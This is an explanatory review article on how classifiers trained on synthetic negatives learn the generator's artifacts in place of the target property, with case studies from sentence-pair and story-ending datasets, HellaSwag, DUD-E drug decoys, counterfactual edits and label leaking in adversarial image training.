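# Synthetic negatives and shortcut learning: when a model learns to recognise the generator instead of the target property

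## What synthetic negatives are and what a model can learn from them

Many machine-learning models have to tell good examples from bad ones. A fact-checking model has to separate true statements from false ones, a search engine has to rank relevant passages above irrelevant ones, and a safety filter has to block harmful requests and allow harmless ones. Developers usually train such a model on labelled examples of both kinds, called positives and negatives, and adjust it until its answers match the labels. The target property is what they want the model to detect or avoid, such as falsity, irrelevance or harmful intent.

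A natural negative is one that nobody made for training, such as a real bug or a mistake that a model made in ordinary use. A synthetic negative is an example made deliberately to lack or violate what the developers want, so that the model has something to reject. The process that makes it is called the generator, and may be a fixed rule, an attack algorithm, a paid crowdworker, a language model or a person writing scenarios. Generators tend to leave traces unrelated to the target property, called artifacts, such as a favourite turn of phrase, a typical length or a faint pattern in the pixels. If every bad example in the training data comes from one generator, a model can succeed by recognising that generator's artifacts without learning what makes an example bad.

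### Why developers make bad examples, and how

Natural negatives are often rare. *HalluPeer* (2026), a collection of scientific peer reviews with planted errors, also reports a search for genuine ones, which found 20 hallucinations (plausible statements without a basis in the facts or the source) in 1,161 reviews from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. At that rate, collecting a thousand examples would mean paying people to read about 58,000 reviews. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that hallucinations in language models' output occur unpredictably, differ from model to model and are expensive to annotate. Planting errors also solves the labelling problem, because whoever plants an error knows exactly which words are wrong.

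Other negatives are dangerous to collect. Developers don't want to wait for an AI agent to wire money to a thief just to get an example of it. In search, irrelevant passages are everywhere, but developers want the deceptive ones. They normally find these by taking passages that an existing search model ranks highly but nobody has marked as relevant. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Hard Negatives Hurt* that this method can only find passages already in the document collection, and that some of the "irrelevant" passages actually answer the query.

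The simplest way to make a negative is to edit a positive. Qiu and colleagues had language models alter marked parts of Wikipedia text by attributing a fact to the wrong person, changing a number or inserting an invented detail. In machine translation, Zhou and colleagues (2021) corrupted good sentences and had a language model rebuild them into fluent text with the wrong meaning, according to *Fact over Fiction* (2026). A developer can also prompt a language model to write the whole negative. Zhang and colleagues gave a model a query and a relevant passage and had it write other passages meant to look relevant without being relevant.

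A third method is to run an attack. An algorithm may alter an image until a classifier mislabels it, or a person may write text meant to override a language model's instructions. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines defences trained largely on demonstrations of such text attacks. Error injection adds an error to otherwise correct work. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes training on about 100,000 incorrect reasoning steps.

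Staged scenarios are harder to classify. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort hallucination benchmarks by whether the errors arose naturally, were elicited under deliberately arranged conditions, or were constructed synthetically. A staged scenario belongs in the second category because the model produces the behaviour itself, but in a situation that somebody wrote. The written situation can contain an artifact, just as an edited sentence can.

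### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but fails when its link with the target property breaks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the usual reference, defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned location and ignored shape. As long as the test pictures come from the same process as the training pictures, no score can show whether a network has learned shape or location.

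They also describe a related medical case. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and because each hospital had its own rate of pneumonia, it could use the hospital to predict the diagnosis instead of signs of the disease. This kind of shortcut is even easier to learn with synthetic negatives, because the source of an example can match its label perfectly.

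*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed formal definition of a shortcut feature. For synthetic negatives, though, ordinary probability is enough to identify the problem.

### What the best possible classifier learns

Let p(x) be the probability of meeting example x among the positives, and g(x) its probability among the generated negatives. Suppose training uses equal numbers of each, and D(x) is the probability the classifier assigns to "good". The standard training loss rewards the classifier at each x by

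p(x) log D(x) + g(x) log(1 − D(x)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/D = g/(1 − D), and therefore

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)).

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) proved this for a classifier that separates real data from a generator's output. They wanted to train the generator until the classifier could do no better than guess. A developer working with synthetic negatives often has the same kind of classifier but hopes it has learned the target property.

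The formula makes the classifier's log-odds for "good" equal to log p(x)/g(x). (Unequal class sizes only add a constant.) Now let n(x) be the distribution of natural negatives, which the model will meet in use. Wherever these probabilities are above zero, the log-odds split into two terms:

log p(x)/g(x) = log p(x)/n(x) + log n(x)/g(x).

The first term compares good examples with naturally bad ones, so it reflects the target property, along with any accidental differences between good and bad examples in natural data. The second compares naturally bad examples with manufactured ones, so it reflects the generator. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) uses the same algebra to break a difficult ratio into easier ones by passing through intermediate distributions. In that paper, samples are available from every intermediate distribution, but a developer who turned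 to synthetic negatives because they lacked natural ones has few or no samples from n.

The training loss therefore cannot separate the terms, because it depends on p and g but not on n. Replacing n with a different distribution could move any amount from one term to the other without changing any classifier's loss. More data from the same generator does not help, and neither does a test set from it. Noise-contrastive estimation, which *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) describes, also trains a classifier to separate data from artificial noise. It can recover the data distribution because the statistician chose the noise and can write down its formula. Nobody has such a formula for the difference between real mistakes and a language model's imitation of them.

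Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) proved in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* that, if the family of classifiers is flexible enough, a classifier can be almost perfect on synthetic data and almost as wrong as possible on real cases that the synthetic data never covers. Nothing computed from the synthetic data alone can rule this out. To demonstrate this, they had four image generators recreate photographs of big cats and bears, then trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. Its error rate was 99.25% on the real images and at most 0.5% on the synthetic ones.

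They stress that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a classifier. When they trained 90 network designs on synthetic images alone, error on synthetic images and error on real images rose and fell together. That is reassuring about synthetic data in general, but less so about synthetic negatives. In their experiment all the training images were generated, so recognising a generator did not help a model name the animal. When only the negatives are synthetic, a model can get the right answer by recognising the generator. This is easy to do, as a separate network told their real and generated images apart almost perfectly, although many of the generated ones were photorealistic.

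### An invented example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a model has two cues about each example. The first, the property cue, reflects the target property and is right for 80% of positives and 80% of negatives. The second, the artifact, appears in 95% of synthetic negatives and 5% of positives. Within each class, the two cues are independent.

The property cue then moves the log-odds up or down by log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, and the artifact moves them by log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The classifier can add these two shifts because the cues are independent.

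| Property cue | Artifact | Log-odds of "good" | Probability of "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| points to good | absent | 4.3 | 99% |
| points to bad | absent | 1.6 | 83% |
| points to good | present | −1.6 | 17% |
| points to bad | present | −4.3 | 1% |

The property cue changes the classifier's confidence but never its prediction. The classifier is right 95% of the time on a test set produced by the same process. A classifier that used only the property cue would score 80%, so a developer choosing between them by test score would choose the first.

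Suppose that natural negatives carry the artifact in only 5% of cases, as positives do. The first term of the decomposition is then exactly the property cue, and the second is the artifact. The classifier catches 5% of natural negatives, while the discarded alternative would have caught 80%. It also rejects 95% of good examples that have been through the generator, such as true articles that a language model has paraphrased. Training sets can include such examples, correctly labelled, as hard positives, but many do not.

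According to Li and colleagues, a shortcut becomes available when a surface feature carries far more information about the label than intent does. In the invented example, the artifact carries 0.71 bits of information about the label and the property cue carries 0.28.

The example is optimistic in assuming that the classifier weighs its cues correctly. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how reliably a feature indicates the label from how easily a network can extract it, which they call availability. In their simulations, networks with hidden layers could rely more on a less reliable feature because it was more available. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, gave a linear model one input that determined the label perfectly and another, ten times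 as large, that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The model fitted all its training data but scored below 40% on a test in which the second input agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to the tendency of standard training to maximise the margin, the distance between the examples and the decision boundary. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that shortcuts can still dominate when the margin is controlled, so margin maximisation cannot be the whole cause. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will learn the target property just because the data contain a clear, reliable cue for it. The model can learn an artifact instead if the artifact is easier to pick up.

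In *Lost in Speech*, Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of false news on data in which people had written every true article and a language model had rewritten every false one. They then had a language model rewrite 290 true Russian articles with instructions to add no falsehoods. One detector flagged 35% of the originals as false and 100% of the rewrites. Another flagged 22% of the originals and 59% of the rewrites. These results match the second prediction of the invented example fully for the first detector and partly for the other.

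The first prediction failed, as the two detectors caught 100% and 96% of a set of human-written falsehoods. They had evidently learned to recognise something besides machine style, but it may not have been falsity. Aristombayeva and colleagues caution that the human-written falsehoods also differed from the true articles in source and register.

The results in *HalluPeer* are more encouraging. Detectors trained on errors injected by one language model performed about as well on errors injected by two others. One detector also found all 20 of the genuine errors, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%, so it flagged roughly 250 sound reviews along with the 20 bad ones. All three models followed the same taxonomy and procedure, so the comparison changed only part of the generator.

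### Two other ways for synthetic negatives to fail

A model trained on synthetic negatives can do badly on real ones without having learned to recognise the generator at all.

The negatives may be too easy. A search model whose only negatives for legal questions are cooking recipes may learn relevance, but only coarsely, and it will struggle with a passage about the wrong statute. Rhodes and colleagues call the statistical side of this problem a "density chasm". When two distributions lie far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly but still estimate the ratio between them badly. In their example, reducing the error linearly took exponentially more samples. Zhang and colleagues treat generic or off-topic negatives as a separate fault from artifacts, and found that the artifacts remained after the generic and off-topic negatives were fixed.

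The negatives may also miss some kinds of real error. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) reports that models trained on synthetic errors did very well on held-out errors of the same kind, but further training on synthetic errors did not necessarily improve results on the errors that summarisation systems produce, which follow a different distribution. *Fact over Fiction* cites a similar objection from Guerreiro and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that synthetic translation errors differ fundamentally from real hallucinations, some of which are repetitive loops or text wholly detached from the source. This kind of gap also appears in the second term of the decomposition, because g(x) is close to zero where n(x) is not. Unlike an artifact, which is a difference unrelated to badness, it is a difference in the kinds of badness that n and g contain.

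The three failures need different fixes. Harder negatives help with the first and more varied errors help with the second, but neither removes an artifact if the same generator makes the new examples. Only the third failure, where the model has learned to recognise the generator, should make it reject good examples just because they have passed through that generator.

Researchers can also check directly whether planted errors cover the mistakes a model makes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* compares the planted errors with the trained models' own mistakes, counting only exact token-for-token matches (a token is a word or piece of a word). The planted errors included nearly all of the models' mistakes, but training on them still did not teach the models to correct themselves. That failure is therefore hard to explain by missing kinds of error.

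## Wrong answers that can be spotted without the question: sentence pairs, story endings and drug decoys

Language researchers documented shortcuts of this kind in 2017 and 2018, in datasets whose wrong answers people had written on request. They used a partial-input baseline, which means they trained a model on only part of each example, too little to solve the task, and measured how often it was still right. If a model can pick out wrong answers without seeing the question, the answers probably contain artifacts.

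### Sentence pairs

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis must be true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or can't be true (contradiction). The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000 such pairs. To build it, researchers showed crowdworkers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. The contradictions are therefore synthetic negatives, generated by people following an instruction.

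Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a basic text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It used only single words and pairs of adjacent words, but it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied premises, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, where guessing scored about 35%.

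The classifier could do this because the workers had habits in how they wrote each type of hypothesis. To write a contradiction, they often used a negation such as "nobody", "no" or "never", or wrote that the person in the photo was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was another sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer and to add a reason or a purpose. Entailed ones were short and vague, with "animal" in place of "dog". Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. The example in SNLI's guidelines turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and both words became signs of entailment.

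Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten datasets at about the same time. Their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, and scored 69.0% on SNLI. They counted 52 SNLI hypotheses containing the word "Nobody", all of them contradictions.

In FN+, the artifact was instead poor grammar. The dataset's builders had made negatives by replacing one word of a sentence with a word that did not preserve its meaning, and many of the results were ungrammatical, such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 50 negatives and 50 positives that their model had labelled correctly. Only 20% of the negatives were grammatical, compared with 88% of the positives.

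A high score without the premise can also come from knowledge about the world, which is not an artifact even though using it isn't inference from a premise. Another of the ten datasets asks, for example, whether a participant in an event was sentient. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on it, against 65.4% for guessing, partly because experts are sentient and campaigns are not.

These baselines show that a shortcut was available, but not how much the full models relied on it. To measure this, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into easy ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it did not. The best of three leading models, given both sentences, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded from this large gap that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But a model that had learned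 only what the hypothesis-only classifier had learned would have scored zero on the hard examples, so the full models had also learned a good deal about how the two sentences relate.

Deleting the easy examples would not necessarily fix the data. If developers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a cue for those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the artifacts across labels. The problem has persisted. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses a hypothesis-only model as its baseline, now built on the pretrained language model ELECTRA.

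### Story endings

The Story Cloze test had been designed with more care. Crowdworkers read the first four sentences of a short story and wrote a right and a wrong ending, each of which had to make sense on its own. The same person wrote both endings, so differences between writers could not reveal the answer. The designers also tested nine baseline systems, and all scored roughly at chance.

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, nevertheless found a difference in style. They trained a linear classifier on the length of each ending, its character sequences, and its word sequences with nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs replaced by their parts of speech. Without the story, it labelled 64.5% of single endings correctly, compared with 50% by chance. On the test itself, which presents the two endings together, it scored 72.4%, 2.3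 points below the best published system.

Right endings contained more adjectives and more uses of "and", while wrong endings more often started with a name and used more negative words such as "hates". Schwartz and colleagues suspect that writing an incoherent ending puts people in a different state of mind, though they did not test this. They note that deceptive writing differs from truthful writing in similar ways.

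Their other comparison is better evidence that the writing task affects how people write. The classifier also distinguished the endings people wrote for their own stories from the right endings other people added to those stories, with 68.5% accuracy. Both kinds of ending are good, so it must have detected differences in how people wrote them.

Clearer instructions may help. In COPA, an older test of everyday reasoning, the writers had to keep their alternatives as brief as possible and avoid names and slang. The style classifier scored 53.2% on COPA, close to chance, though the test has only 1,000 examples, which may explain part of the low score.

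### Filtering the wrong answers against a detector

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, tried to remove such artifacts automatically. SWAG is a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. Each question gives a caption, the start of the next caption and four possible endings. The right one is usually the real continuation, and a language model wrote the others. To choose among the machine-written endings, they introduced a procedure called adversarial filtering:

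1. A language model writes 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each caption, and the researchers begin with nine of them.
2. They split the questions at random into a training part (80%) and a test part (20%), and train a classifier on the first part to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the test part, they look for wrong endings that the classifier rates below the real one. For each caption they swap two of these easy endings for unused candidates that the classifier rates higher.
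4. They repeat the process with a new random split and a newly trained classifier until its accuracy stops falling.

Crowdworkers then removed endings that were gibberish or that they preferred to the real one. The filtering classifier combined four small models that used features such as length, predictability, word choice and sentence structure. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance.

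The finished dataset looked hard, since the best model scored 59.2% and people scored 88%. However, a network with more powerful word representations than the filter's scored about 43% when given only the four endings, where chance is 25%, which already suggested that artifacts had survived. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained.

BERT, a much larger pretrained language model from Google, soon scored 86.7%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *HellaSwag*. When they trained and tested BERT on the endings alone, it still scored 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words of each ending, it scored 60.4%, higher than the previous best model had scored with the whole question.

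They then repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier. BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75% on endings from the language model behind SWAG, because that model had not generated enough endings that BERT misclassified as real. Accuracy fell below 30% on endings from GPT, a newer language model. Filtering can only select from what the generator produces, so a stronger filter helps little when the generator is weak.

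HellaSwag, the dataset they built from GPT's endings, has 70,000 questions based on video captions and how-to articles. People scored 95.6% and BERT scored 47.3%, even though BERT had trained on questions made in the same way. The earlier leading model, which had scored 59% on SWAG, fell to 33%, so filtering against a strong detector had also worked against a weaker one.

Adversarial filtering worked less well when the filter was weaker than the model being tested. Zellers and colleagues made a version of the how-to questions with a smaller BERT as the filter, and the larger BERT scored 63% on it. Filtering removes the artifacts that a particular model can find, and a better model may find others. Zellers and colleagues expected this and proposed building a new dataset whenever models solved the old one.

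Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, retested HellaSwag with newer models. On average, 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same when the researchers deleted the question. Google's Gemma 3 12B scored 79.2% with the question and 64.6% without it. All ten models in one comparison correctly answered the same 18% of questions from the endings alone. Models that had memorised the dataset could also do this, but memorisation would not explain why predictions often stayed the same when they were wrong.

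An AI model that annotated the questions found utterly implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of them. One such ending was advice to use seats of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". The model also found language errors in 24.1% of right endings, and in at least one wrong ending for 68.6% of questions. Much of that difference could arise because each question has three wrong endings. If each contained errors as often as a right ending does, independently of the others, about 56% of questions would have at least one wrong ending with a language error.

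General-purpose models can often choose the right ending just by preferring the more natural text, so they need not have learned anything specific to HellaSwag. The shortcut is also not limited to filtered data. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, Gemma scored 77.1% without the question and 86.4% with it. On Winogrande, where the possible answers are single words, it scored 49.8% without the question, which is chance level.

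Another way to make hard examples is to have people write them while a model tries to answer. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) applied this method to sentence pairs in several rounds. It reports that a model trained only on the new data scored 43.3% in the second round and 43.0% in the third, while a version given only the hypotheses scored 42.6% and 41.5%. Both models did badly, so their nearly equal scores do not mean that the hypotheses gave much away. The full model also scored about 86% on MultiNLI, so the training data were usable, but the new test questions were too hard for it.

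### Drug decoys

Partial-input baselines have exposed the same problem in drug discovery. Before testing molecules in a laboratory, chemists use computers to predict which ones will bind to a protein involved in a disease. A popular benchmark, DUD-E, covers 102 proteins and has 22,886 molecules known to bind, called actives, and more than a million decoys, which are presumed not to bind. The generator in this case is a rule that selects decoys whose physical properties resemble those of the actives but whose structures differ. For each active, the rule discards the 75% of candidates most similar to it in structure, to avoid picking molecules that would bind.

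Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, trained neural networks on three-dimensional models of each molecule docked in its protein, and a second set of networks with a single dummy atom in place of the protein. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random active above a random decoy, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both sets averaged 0.98 across the 102 proteins, and the two scores for a protein differed by 0.001 on average.

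The networks trained with the protein hardly used it. When Chen and colleagues removed the protein from the test data, the average AUC stayed at 0.98. A far simpler method, which labels a molecule based on the most similar molecules in the training set, scored above 0.90 for 97 of the 102 proteins. Predicting whether a molecule fits a protein should depend on both, so the networks had not learned the intended task.

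There were two possible reasons. Molecules that bind to the same protein often resemble each other, so a network could identify actives by their similarity to known ones, which Chen and colleagues call analogue bias. Only the second reason, which they call decoy bias, involves recognising the generator, because the network would be detecting traces of the rule that selected the decoys.

To separate the two, they trained networks on one protein's molecules and tested them on every other protein's. They then repeated the tests using molecules known to bind to other proteins in the collection as decoys, so the decoys no longer came from DUD-E's selection rule. The networks received no information about the proteins in either test.

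| Protein used for testing | AUC with DUD-E's decoys | AUC with other proteins' actives as decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.983 | 0.927 |
| Different, with a similar function | 0.835 | 0.682 |
| Different, with a different function | 0.618 | 0.500 |

The bottom row gives the clearest evidence that networks recognised the generator. A network trained on an unrelated protein did better than chance with DUD-E's decoys, but not with decoys from elsewhere. In one extreme case, networks trained on 11 unrelated proteins each scored above 0.9 on the protein COMT, although COMT's actives were no more similar to the actives in training than to the decoys.

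The top row shows that decoy bias was only part of the problem. Most of the success on a familiar protein remained when the decoys were changed, which Chen and colleagues attribute to analogue bias, the recognition of relatives of known drugs. Recognising these relatives can be useful, but it would not help chemists find a new kind of molecule or a drug for an unfamiliar protein.

The problem remained when networks trained on several proteins at once. Those trained on ten proteins and tested on the other 92 averaged 0.80, whether or not they were given the protein, and fell to around chance with the new decoys. For comparison, Vina, a conventional docking program that estimates binding from physical interactions, averaged 0.725 on DUD-E.

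*Generating property-matched decoy molecules using deep learning* describes DeepCoy, a neural network that designs decoys to match the actives' properties more closely than earlier decoys did. Their average structural similarity to the actives was about the same as before (0.26, compared with 0.25), so the closer match should not have produced more decoys that actually bind. But matching measured properties more closely does not rule out other traces of the network that designed the molecules. The review *Scoring Functions for Protein-Ligand Binding Affinity Prediction Using Structure-based Deep Learning* repeats the advice to test models given only the molecule and models given only the protein.

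### Editing examples to flip the label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, proposed a way to balance artifacts across labels, as Gururangan and colleagues had recommended. They paid crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews while changing no more than necessary. Other workers edited SNLI pairs to fit each of the other two labels. The original and edited examples together make up the counterfactually augmented data.

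If a worker rewrites a positive review of a horror film as a negative one, the word "horror" appears once with each label and stops being a useful cue. Workers also turned negative reviews into positive ones, so an edited review was as likely to be positive as negative. Detecting an edit therefore would not reveal a review's label, whereas it would if only the negatives were synthetic.

A small neural network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on other originals but only 55.7% on edited ones. When trained on both kinds, it scored 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on edited reviews. On SNLI, a hypothesis-only model trained on the original data scored 69%, but one trained on the combined data did little better than guessing. By that measure, the edits removed most of the artifact.

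Those results do not show that the models had learned the target property. The same workers edited the training and test reviews under the same instructions, and their edits had patterns of their own. A network trained only on edited reviews scored 89.1% on other edited reviews but 62.5% on originals. BERT handled the change from original to edited reviews much better, so the size of the problem also depended on the model.

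A fairer test uses data from another source. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on three sets of SNLI examples and tested each resulting model on MultiNLI. One set contained 1,700 original examples, another added edited versions of them, for 8,300 in total, and the third contained 8,300 unedited examples. Adding the edited versions to the 1,700 originals helped, but using more unedited examples helped just as much. Huang and colleagues note that if editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, there is no obvious reason to edit. They also cite an earlier reading comprehension study with a similar result.

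One test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the right answer. On this test, the model trained with edited examples did worse than the models trained on either set of unedited ones. Huang and colleagues suspect that the workers had again used negation to create contradictions, which would have strengthened the original artifact.

Minimal edits also add little variety. The augmented set had about 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set of the same size. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) also identifies the lack of variety in the edits as a problem. Workers change only some of the features that determine a label, and a model trained on their edits may fail to learn the others.

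Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, therefore had a language model make looser edits that changed more of each text. Training on these edits improved sentiment classification on data from the same source and from other sources, and in some settings it worked better than training on human edits. Huang and colleagues still see a use for minimal edits in test sets, where experts can design them to check for a particular shortcut.

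## Adversarial images: when the perturbation gives away the label

Reversing the sentiment of a film review changes its correct label, but images edited for adversarial training keep their original labels. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In adversarial training, developers alter the training images this way and teach the classifier to label them correctly anyway. The target property is whatever the picture shows.

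Attacked images are counterexamples rather than synthetic negatives, because the classifier is not meant to reject them. Recognising that an image has been attacked would not help the classifier, since attacked images come from every class. The alteration creates a shortcut only if it reveals the image's class.

### The fast gradient sign method

Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014. It turns a clean image x into an attacked image x′ in one step:

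x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here y is the true label and J is the loss, which measures how badly the classifier does on that label. The gradient ∇ₓ J shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an ε of 8 shifts each one by about 3% of the range.

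Because the FGSM formula includes the true label, the perturbation can carry information about that label. The gradient also depends on the classifier's weights, which makes the classifier part of the generator. FGSM's output therefore changes as the classifier trains, whereas a crowdworker's habits stay the same while a model trains on their sentences.

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and attacked half of the images in each training batch. They used FGSM in one run and, in another, a one-step attack that moves the image towards the class the classifier considers least likely. The second attack does not require the true label. They tested each classifier with the attack it had trained on.

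| Attack | Clean images | Size 2 | Size 4 | Size 8 | Size 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (uses the true label) | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least likely class (does not) | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The first classifier was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. An attack is supposed to make the task harder, so even a perfect defence should only bring accuracy back to the clean level. Kurakin and colleagues point out that higher accuracy would mean the attack was helping the classifier, so the result is a warning sign.

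"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" calls it label leaking when a classifier is right about an attacked image if the attack uses the image's true label, but wrong if it doesn't. The paper also found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images in an older classifier of handwritten digits. Nobody had noticed them because the attacks caused far more errors than the leaks prevented, so accuracy on attacked images stayed below accuracy on clean ones.

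They explain the effect by arguing that a one-step attack using the true label makes such a simple, predictable change that the classifier can learn to recognise it. The effect vanished with iterative attacks, which take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. They presume that the output of such attacks is too varied to recognise. But iterative attacks are also much stronger. A classifier trained on the least-likely-class attack scored only 23.5% against an iterative version of FGSM at size 8, no better than one without adversarial training. The effect's disappearance therefore doesn't prove that predictability was the cause.

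They also trained a classifier with a version of FGSM that used the classifier's own predicted label instead of the true one. It scored 40.9% on ordinary FGSM images with perturbations of size 8, compared with 85.3% after training with the true label and 37.9% with no adversarial training. The two versions produce identical perturbations whenever the classifier's prediction is right. When it is wrong, only the true-label version can reveal the correct answer. Nearly all the apparent robustness from true-label training depended on this difference.

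### Leaking when training withholds the label

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, 2017) reports the same effect in a classifier that had never trained on perturbations made with the true label. The classifier was trained with the least-likely-class attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. It scored 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% on FGSM images with perturbations of size 16. But the test attack used the true label, and accuracy stayed below the clean level when it didn't. There is a hint of the same effect in Kurakin and colleagues' results, where a classifier trained with randomly chosen target classes scored 76.4% on clean images and 76.5% on FGSM images with perturbations of size 8.

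Na and colleagues argue that leaking is a natural result of adversarial training and propose a geometric explanation. FGSM computes the gradient once, at the clean image, and takes its whole step in that direction. They found that after adversarial training, the gradient a short way along that path could point slightly the opposite way, so continuing in the original direction lowers the loss after first raising it. An iterative attack would detect this change because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

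The perturbation may reveal the true label even if the formula doesn't use it. With ten classes, the class a classifier rates least likely for a truck may well differ from the one it rates least likely for a cat, so the least likely class could be a clue to the label. An attack made with a false label should distinguish the two explanations. If FGSM merely overshoots, the picture should still determine the classifier's output. If the classifier infers the label from the perturbation, it should output the false label.

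### Catastrophic overfitting

Researchers later ran the false-label test on classifiers with a more serious problem, the sudden failure that can occur in fast adversarial training. This method trains on one-step attacks, which developers like because training takes a fraction of the time it would with the usual multi-step attack, projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD needs a new gradient for every step and keeps the image within distance ε of the original.

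Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe the failure, called catastrophic overfitting, in *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*. Within a single epoch (one pass through the training data), accuracy on PGD images drops to 0% while accuracy on FGSM images climbs towards 100%. In their CIFAR-10 runs, this happened around epoch 30 with plain FGSM and around epoch 180 when each attack started from a random point near the image.

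In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the weights every 100 batches to examine the collapse more closely. Between one saved version and the next, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also moved the weights gradually from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The classifier lost 69–77% of its robustness, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. The training loss was computed only on FGSM images, so it provided almost no signal for correcting the collapse.

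### The self-fitting account

He, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the false-label test in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They gave each image a random label, used that label in the FGSM formula and measured how often the classifier predicted it. A normal classifier should do so less than 10% of the time, because chance is 10% with ten classes and the attack pushes the classifier away from the label in the formula. After catastrophic overfitting, the classifier predicted the random label more than 90% of the time at perturbation size 16 and about 40% of the time at size 8.

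He and colleagues call this self-fitting. The classifier's own gradient puts information about the label into the perturbation, and the classifier learns to use that information instead of the picture. They also gradually increased the perturbation on one image. A small perturbation made the classifier less likely to choose the label used in the attack, but one close to full size made it choose that label, whichever of the ten it was. Na and colleagues described the same pattern, but here the answer came from the perturbation once it was large enough. The two explanations are therefore compatible in these classifiers, although the test doesn't show what happened in the earlier ImageNet and CIFAR-10 models.

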